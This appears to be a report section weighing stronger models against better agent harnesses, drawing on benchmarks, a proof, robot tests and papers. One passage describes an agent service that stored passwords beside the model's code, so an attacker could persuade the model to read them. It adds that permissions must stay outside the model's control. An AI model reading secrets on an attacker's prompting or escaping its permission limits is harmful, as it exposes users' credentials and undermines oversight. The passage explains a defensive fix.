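### Physics calculations with and without the web

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and someone from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. In one, the solver has to calculate when information starts to come out of a certain kind of black hole. This involves finding a paper on a five-dimensional version, adapting its equations to four dimensions, and writing a program to solve them, with special care at the end points, where the equations break down. One of that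 paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem.

The agents worked without hints in two settings. They could run programs in both, but could search the web in only one.

| Agent | Correct with web search and programs | Correct with programs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
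| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 49 correct answers cost about $2.30 per problem. Graders first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then checked and found mistakes in their own solutions. The weaker agents made errors that an expert would have spotted. For example, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas for the black hole problem without changing them.

Removing web access made little difference, and with only one run per agent, all the changes could be due to chance. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. So these agents hardly needed to use anything outside their own computers.

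The agents may still have needed more than a single reply. Every run let them write and run programs, and they seem to have done so heavily. Even without the web, Astra read about 24 times as many tokens as it wrote. Because the problems are short, this suggests many rounds of running a script and reading the output. The results therefore support Branwen's claim about choosing one's own computation, but don't show that a system needs to change anything in the outside world. The natural next experiment would be a run without tools.

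A person had also already chosen these problems and stated them precisely. In physics, someone has to develop a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something calculable before the calculation can start. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler related problem when the first one proves too hard. They also note that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. But a tool could suggest problems just as easily as an agent could, so agents seem to lack judgement, which permission to act wouldn't supply.

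### A proof by a team of agents

Agents have made such breakthroughs in mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a whole number, for instance, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorisation fails there.

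The proof concerns the elements of the class group that give the neutral element when five copies of the same element are combined. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) explains that the proof establishes an average of exactly 2 such elements per class group across a family called the imaginary quadratic fields. Every class group has at least one such element, the neutral element. If every group had either one or five, an average of 2 would mean that a quarter of them had five.

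Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding result for the number 3 in 1971. For 5, mathematicians had been unable to show even that the average stays below some fixed limit, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The new proof is 191 pages long. Google DeepMind reports that the main theorem has been checked in Lean, but had not released the code by 5 December. The proof's last sections draw on the study of flows on spaces of lattices, which mathematicians rarely use in this area, as Faisal points out in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026).

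Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, who also used a second research agent. Because of his involvement, it is hard to say how far the agents could have got alone. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that the same system had produced six papers by 25 November with no human input beyond the prompt. One paper gives a way to factor whole numbers that is provably faster than the method that had been the best proven one since 1992.

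The strongest systems for research mathematics are now typically general language models in an agent harness, according to Aarhus University. A system that gave a single reply would have to write all 191 pages of the proof without checking a step or abandoning a bad idea. However, Cogentic had one well-defined problem and a clear end point, much like one of Drexler's services, and it needed control only over its own files and programs, so it would be wrong to count the proof as a success for agents with broad goals.

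### Foreseeing what an action will do

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, agrees that general AI has to act, but doubts that language models are the right basis for it. An agent can't plan, he argues, unless it can predict what its actions will do, and a model that has mainly learned to predict text has no reliable way to do so. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed giving a machine a separate world model W, which predicts the next state from the current one and a possible action:

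ŝ′ = W(ŝ, a)

The machine would use W to predict the outcomes of several sequences of actions, estimate how good each outcome would be, and carry out the sequence with the best one. In the agent loop, the agent sees the new state only after it has acted. A world model lets it compare predicted outcomes beforehand, which matters most when it can't undo an action. LeCun's version would predict abstract features, such as whether a cup will fall, rather than every pixel. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, around this idea.

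The results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence against LeCun. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra formed working models of the mechanics of unfamiliar games as it played. It kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans, and built its own tools. It beat the human baseline on nearly every level, which it could hardly have done without predicting what its actions would do. LeCun could reply that a grid with 16 colours and fixed rules leaves out most of what makes the physical world hard to predict, such as weight, friction and soft materials. Robots provide a better test of whether AI can handle those difficulties.

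In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

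Astra played every melody on a toy piano, solved every sum on an abacus and fitted every part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked to its goal each time. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

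This pattern partly supports LeCun. The models did best where objects are rigid and movements simple, and worst with laundry, which changes shape in the hand. But the failures could also come from poor finger control rather than poor foresight, and the test can't separate the two. In Anthropic's own robot tests, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose.

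Progress has also been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second at controlling robots, ahead of every system designed for the job. Across five benchmarks, the best system in November could do 43% of tasks in at least four out of five attempts, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but it also reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

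新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October test, run in simulation, of four leading but slightly older language models. They beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to one such system at tasks like opening doors and pouring. When the researchers removed the feedback on how far each movement had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. An agent that could accurately foresee the effects of its movements would have depended less on that feedback.

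In another trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After the researchers told it to hold the handles, it picked the pot up with both hands. The robot was physically able to lift the pot and the model could follow the advice, but the model had failed to work out beforehand what would happen if it held the pot anywhere else.

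## A stronger model or a better system around it

Developers could improve the robot that gripped the pot badly by training a model that predicts how the pot will tip, or by adding software that tries each grip in a simulator before the arm moves. Most weaknesses of agents can likewise be addressed by improving either the model or the system around it.

Let G(m, s) be the share of unfamiliar kinds of work that an agent can do with model m and surrounding system s. The system includes the harness, its memory and tools, and any other agents. For the same money and time, developers could aim for a better model m′ or a better system s′, so the question is which of these gains is larger:

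G(m′, s) − G(m, s)  or  G(m, s′) − G(m, s)

An agent needs both a strong model and a good system around it. A higher score on one test doesn't show that an agent has become more general, because generality means doing many kinds of work. A special harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score almost to full marks on one ARC-AGI-3 game but didn't improve its score on another.

### One set of weights for every task

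Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most formal case for a better system in *Position*, a theoretical paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that scaling up a single model won't be enough for AGI and that "agentic AI" is the way forward. In their main analysis, agentic AI means a team of specialist models, each with its own weights, and a router that sends every request to the right one.

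Their first argument, the "average trap", is that a single model has to compromise. Suppose there are K kinds of task and task k makes up a share αₖ of the work. Each task has its own best weights θₖ, but the single model must use the same weights θ for all of them. If the weights were just one number, its average loss would be roughly

L(θ) ≈ Σ αₖ Lₖ(θₖ) + Σ (αₖhₖ/2)(θ − θₖ)²

The first sum is what the specialists would achieve. The second is the penalty for compromising, where hₖ measures how quickly performance on task k falls as the weights move away from their best value for that task. If the best value is 0 for booking appointments and 10 for filing expense claims, and the two tasks are equally common and sensitive, the best compromise is 5, which is not ideal for either task. If bookings are three times as sensitive, the best compromise is 2.5.

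A real network has billions of weights, though, and it reads the request before it acts, so it can behave one way for bookings and another for expense claims. The penalty is zero whenever some set of weights suits every task. Liao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the tasks' best weights differ and that each has no equally good settings nearby. But very large networks usually have many equally good settings. The next step of their argument also assumes that the model is large enough to fit all its training data. Such a model would not have to trade off one task against another, at least on that data.

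The trap describes a real problem. When researchers train one network on several tasks, an update that helps one task sometimes harms another. They call this negative transfer. But the derivation doesn't show that the harm must persist as models grow.

### How much data the specialists save

The second argument concerns data. Let D be the number of independent ways in which the inputs to a task can vary. Spacing examples a tenth of the way apart takes about 10 examples on a line, 100 in a square and 10²⁰ in a space of 20 dimensions. Liao and colleagues therefore take the single model's error to fall with the number of examples N as N^(−1/D). Each specialist faces only d dimensions, so its error falls as N^(−1/d), which is much faster. For K specialists, they get

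team's error / single model's error ≈ K · N^(1/D − 1/d)

With ten specialists (K = 10), D = 20 and d = 5, the exponent is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. At a million examples, the ratio is 10 × 0.126 = 1.26, so the single model does better. The team does better only above about 4.6 million examples.

That break-even point depends heavily on two details of the calculation. The specialists have to split the training data, so each gets only N/K examples, which the paper includes at first but drops from the final ratio. The ratio also adds up the errors of all ten specialists, although each request goes to only one of them.

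| Training examples | Ratio as published | With the data divided | Also counting one specialist per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.26 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 4.6 million | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| 100 million | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first correction moves the break-even point to 100 million examples, and the second moves it down to about 22, so the formula can't predict which design would do better with a given amount of data. If its exponents are right, the team eventually pulls ahead, but its lead grows slowly, with each tenfold increase in data lowering the ratio by about 29%. The advantage that Liao and colleagues call exponential grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, not with the amount of data.

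### Giving the single model the same advantages

The exponents depend on an uneven comparison. Liao and colleagues assume that the examples for each task lie on a surface with few dimensions, such as 5, inside a larger space of 20. The specialists can exploit this structure, while the single model has to learn as if examples could appear anywhere in the larger space.

To see why this is unfair, suppose a simple learner answers every question by copying the answer from the most similar example it has seen. If the tasks' surfaces are well separated, the nearest example to a new booking is another booking, and its distance depends on 5 dimensions rather than 20. The learner's error therefore falls at the same rate as the team's, even though it has no router or specialists. Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that nearest-neighbour methods adapt to the local dimension of their data.

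The case for the team also assumes that routing adds little error. In the paper's analysis, the error rate of a neural-network router grows as √(K/N), where K is the number of specialists and N is the number of examples the router has learned from. Ignoring constants, a router for ten specialists with 1,000 examples would send about 10% of requests to the wrong one. Liao and colleagues reply that agents can keep generating feedback by acting, so the router's data is effectively unlimited. That is plausible for software with automatic tests, but feedback on other tasks can be slow, and a rejected expense claim may take weeks to come back.

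Tasks also overlap. If the shared part makes up a fraction γ of what a specialist needs to learn, the paper puts the ratio of the data needed for a target error ε at

team's data / single model's data ∝ K^d · ε^((1−γ)(D−d))

For ε = 0.1 and the same numbers as before, a team of specialists with nothing in common would need one ten-billionth as much data as the single model. With half of the material shared, it would need about 1/300 as much, and with two-thirds shared it would have no advantage. Liao and colleagues point out that the team keeps some advantage unless the overlap is complete, but this is true only if the target error is small enough. Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, which suggests that real tasks overlap considerably.

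A single network can even contain its own specialists. In a mixture of experts, a design that Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied to large language models in 2017, some layers consist of many small sub-networks called experts, and a gate chooses a few of them for each token:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weight gᵢ(x) is zero for every expert the gate doesn't choose. With 64 experts and two active at a time, the model uses only 1/32 of its expert weights on each token. Training adjusts the gate together with the experts, so nobody has to decide in advance what each expert is for. In 2024, the French company Mistral AI checked whether the experts in its Mixtral model specialized by subject and found no obvious pattern.

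Liao and colleagues accept that a mixture of experts matches the routing part of their theory, and count its success as support. But that success supports the value of specialisation, which a single model can have, more than the need for separate agents. Liao and colleagues add that agents can reason over many steps, use tools and pass work along more complicated routes. A single general model in a loop can also reason over many steps and use tools.

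Liao and colleagues' analysis of those more complicated routes does yield useful advice. An error passes from agent to agent, and each handover makes it larger or smaller. If each handover multiplies the error by 1.2, it is about six times as large after ten handovers. If each multiplies it by 0.8, it shrinks to about a tenth. They therefore recommend putting critics after long chains of work and checks before important decisions. When real teams of agents fail, however, Liao and colleagues blame poor design and describe most current frameworks as "masquerading as true Agentic AI", which leaves few results that could count against their theory.

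Most deployed teams aren't the kind the theory describes. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem again in November had different tasks and context windows, but all ran on Claude Fable 5.2. Copies of one model share the same weights, so any average trap would affect them all equally.

### Context, memory and skills

Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, makes a more practical case that fits agents built on one general model. Gu, a researcher at Berkeley, writes an agent's performance over a long task as

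P = Φ(R, M, C, S, O, G)

R is the model's reasoning, M is memory, and C is how the harness assembles the context. S is the choice of tools, helpers and reusable procedures, which Gu calls skills. O is the loop that runs everything, and G covers checking and permissions. Training a stronger model mainly improves R. Gu says this breakdown is a way of organising the problem and that nobody can calculate Φ.

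Gu treats three of these factors as bottlenecks. The first is context, since a larger window also lets in more irrelevant text. The second is memory, which can go out of date, as when a note still gives a file's old location. Gu's open-source harness, CheetahClaws, stores a confidence level and a date with each entry and uses them to choose which entries to retrieve. The third is the choice of skills, where a helper can return a plausible result that nothing in the system checks.

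A stronger model may make these failures rarer, but some part of the system must still control which actions the agent may take and keep a record of them. Gu expects critics to reply that stronger models will solve these problems by themselves. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a weakness that the company fixed in the system around the model. An early version of its agent service kept passwords in the same container as the code Claude wrote, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read them. Anthropic moved the passwords to where Claude's code couldn't reach them. Giving Claude a password with limited powers would have relied on Claude not finding a way to misuse it, which becomes less safe as the model gets smarter.

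This is a convincing reason to expect that agents will always need a harness, but it is weaker evidence about where the next gain in generality will come from. Restricting an agent's access to stored passwords makes it safer but doesn't enable it to do a new kind of work.

Gu's evidence on performance is also ambiguous. Gu cites Anthropic's finding that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 helpers, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. But in a related analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of a team's advantage may come from using more computation. This is close to what one would expect from the best-known argument against clever system design.

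### The bitter lesson

That argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that AI developers still quote often. Sutton observes that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses much more computation overtakes those programs.

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep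 improving with more computation.

For agents, the lesson is that developers should be wary of building a harness with fixed rules for how the model splits up a task, what it remembers and when it checks its work. Those rules are based on the engineers' ideas about how to do the job, and a later model may learn a better way.

DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, was an early test of how many different tasks one network could learn. The 1.2-billion-parameter model used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind turned text, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of token sequence and trained Gato to continue recorded examples. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

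Gato showed that a single network can act in very different settings. But it matched or beat average human scores in 23 Atari games, while a version DeepMind trained only on Atari beat them in 44. That looks like a generalist's penalty like the one Liao and colleagues describe, although Gato was tiny by current standards, and its developers thought a larger model might close the gap.

The lesson doesn't rule out every harness. Running four attempts and keeping the best is a form of search, and so is letting a thousand agents look for a proof. Automated search can also write the harness. The blog post *Meta-Harness* describes a coding agent that reads the records of earlier runs, works out what went wrong and proposes changes. The resulting harnesses beat the best handmade ones at classifying text, solving olympiad-level mathematics and working on the command line.

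### Harness features that newer models made unnecessary

Some harness features have become obsolete within months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early as it approached its own estimate of its context window's limit. Anthropic responded by clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a handover file. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't stop early, so the resets only added cost and delay. A harness for building whole applications also made Opus 4.5 work in "sprints", one feature at a time. Anthropic removed the sprints when Opus 4.6 came out, and the new model worked coherently for more than two hours to build a browser-based music program.

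In July, Anthropic deleted over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent Claude Code for its newer models, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). i-SCOOP reports that the company measured no loss on its coding tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar's explanation that examples tend to constrain these models. The software company Vercel also removed 80% of its agent's tools, and the agent then needed fewer steps and tokens, according to *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*.

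Those cuts show that the new models no longer needed certain help, but not how much better they were. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares models more directly. On BrowseComp, with the same system for summarising old context, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its budget for summaries, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The Opus models were much better at deciding what to keep.

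The same article contains equally good evidence that a better system can improve results without a change of model. Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp when every tool result went straight into its context window, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results first. This change also gave the model more control, whereas the sprints and long instructions had told it how to work.

Some harness features that Anthropic tested remained useful as its models improved. Working as a single agent, Opus 4.5 built a program for making retro video games, but the game it produced didn't respond to the player's controls. A harness with a planner, a builder and a separate tester produced a working game at more than 20 times the cost. With Opus 4.6, the tester became unnecessary for easier work but still caught missing functions in harder projects. In a music program, for instance, it found that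 users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

Anthropic concludes that the set of useful harness designs changes as models improve but doesn't shrink. If so, the fact that engineers remove old features is poor evidence that the harness matters less, since they may be adding new ones for harder work. But the sprint and reset examples suggest that any particular advantage from a harness may be short-lived.

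### Skills, local information and permission

In 2026, developers were still making confident, conflicting predictions about whether stronger models would replace the systems built around them. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) says that almost all of a team's harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models", and that teams that treat it as permanent will spend a year removing it. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) instead treats the model as one part of the agent and recommends a permanent fix to the system every time the agent makes a mistake.

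*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) makes the most detailed case for improving the system around the model. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI spent five months building a software product in which the coding agent Codex wrote every line. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work, which produced about 1,500 accepted code changes and roughly a million lines of code. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to the agent's working environment rather than its ability. When Codex failed, the engineers looked for a missing tool, document or rule.

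A single long instruction file worked badly because it took up space needed for the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a page of about 100 lines that listed where to find everything else. They also gave the agent access to the program's logs and wrote automatic checks that included instructions for correcting violations.

The project is impressive, but it had no comparison group. OpenAI released several better coding models during those months, so some of the speed may have come from them. Lopopolo also says nobody yet knows how such a system will change as models improve.

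It still helps to explain why the predictions conflict. Much of what the engineers added was information about their own project, such as decisions people had made in a chat thread. A stronger model wouldn't have that information either, unless someone gave it access. A harness supplies at least three things: working methods, local information and limits on what the agent may do. Training can replace the first, as it did with sprints. It can't supply one company's account codes in advance, and it can't replace limits, which are effective only if the model can't ignore them. The bitter lesson therefore applies most strongly to the general methods in a harness, which are also the part most relevant to generality.

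### When training absorbs the harness

Some people consider the choice between a stronger model and a better system false, because developers now train models in the kind of environment where they will work. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes a cycle in which engineers add a feature to the harness, train the model to do the same thing, and then delete the feature. OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction, which began as a harness feature.

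On this account, a harness is partly a prototype of the next model. Developers can use it to try a new way of working within days, and successful attempts can become training data. That next model in turn makes a more ambitious harness worth building. Auto-GPT had an ambitious loop in 2023, but its model wasn't reliable enough to benefit from it.

McAteer expects permissions and the interface with people to remain outside the model, since a model that controlled its own permissions wouldn't really be restricted by them. This agrees with Gu's argument. McAteer also believes that agents suddenly became useful around Christmas 2025 because models and harnesses had improved together. The explanation is reasonable, but McAteer doesn't measure how much each contributed.

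If models and harnesses develop together, the effect of a harness depends on the model, which would explain why models often do best in their own developer's harness. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found the same dependence in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 18 models. On GAIA, switching from a general harness to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. On a test of scientific data analysis, a specialised harness made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. The researchers suspect that companies that can adjust a model and its harness to each other will have an advantage that outsiders can't easily copy, though their data can't confirm this.

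Still, a developer planning next year's budget faces a real choice between spending on the model and spending on the harness. The two also don't contribute equally to the cycle. If useful methods keep ending up in the weights, developers may discover them while building the harness and then make them general by training them into the model.

### What would separate the views

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure directly how much the model and the harness around it each contribute to benchmark scores. After allowing for cost and differences between benchmarks, they found that the choice of harness explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model. In the strongest cases, a better harness achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

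But the result depends on which models and harnesses are in the data. Adding a model from 2020 would make models look far more important, and adding a harness with no tools would do the same for harnesses. Many of the harnesses were also designed for the benchmark they ran on, so they may have raised that score without making the agent more general. The data has no useful trend over time, so it can't show whether harnesses are becoming more or less important.

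On ARC-AGI-3, whether the model or the system around it seems to matter more depends on which scores are compared. Turning on its developer's memory features raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, while replacing it with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later raised the score in the standard harness by less than 8. But between March and November, the best score in the standard harness rose by about 81 points with better models and no special memory features. A fair comparison would measure each gain against the effort behind it. It would also need harder tasks, because GPT-6 Astra's score with the memory features left almost no room for improvement.

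A better experiment would combine an old and a new model with an old and a new harness, giving four agents. All four would have the same budget per task and work on many kinds of job that neither the model's nor the harness's developers had seen. The interaction between the two improvements is

I = G(m′, s′) − G(m′, s) − G(m, s′) + G(m, s)

If the agent completes 30% of the jobs with the old model and harness, 45% with only the new model, 40% with only the new harness and 70% with both, then I is 15 points. The new model alone adds 15 of the 40 points gained, and the new harness alone adds 10. The other 15 appear only when the two are used together, so they can't be credited to either one.

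Repeating the experiment with each new generation would help to separate the views, because they make different predictions:

| View | One generation | Several generations |
|---|---|---|
| The model matters more | The new model gets most of the gain even in the old harness | The harness's advantage shrinks, even on harder jobs |
| The system matters more | The old model gets most of the gain in the new harness | The harness's advantage lasts or grows |
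| They develop together | Much of the gain needs both | A feature first helps as part of the harness, and later models manage without it |

Liao and colleagues' theory needs a different test, one that compares a team of specialists with a single general model that has the same total number of parameters, training data and computing budget. The general model would also need the same loop and tools, and ideally its own internal experts. Some of the jobs should fall between the specialists' fields, because a router has no obvious specialist to choose for them. One example is an expense claim that depends on a travel rule, a bank record and an old email.
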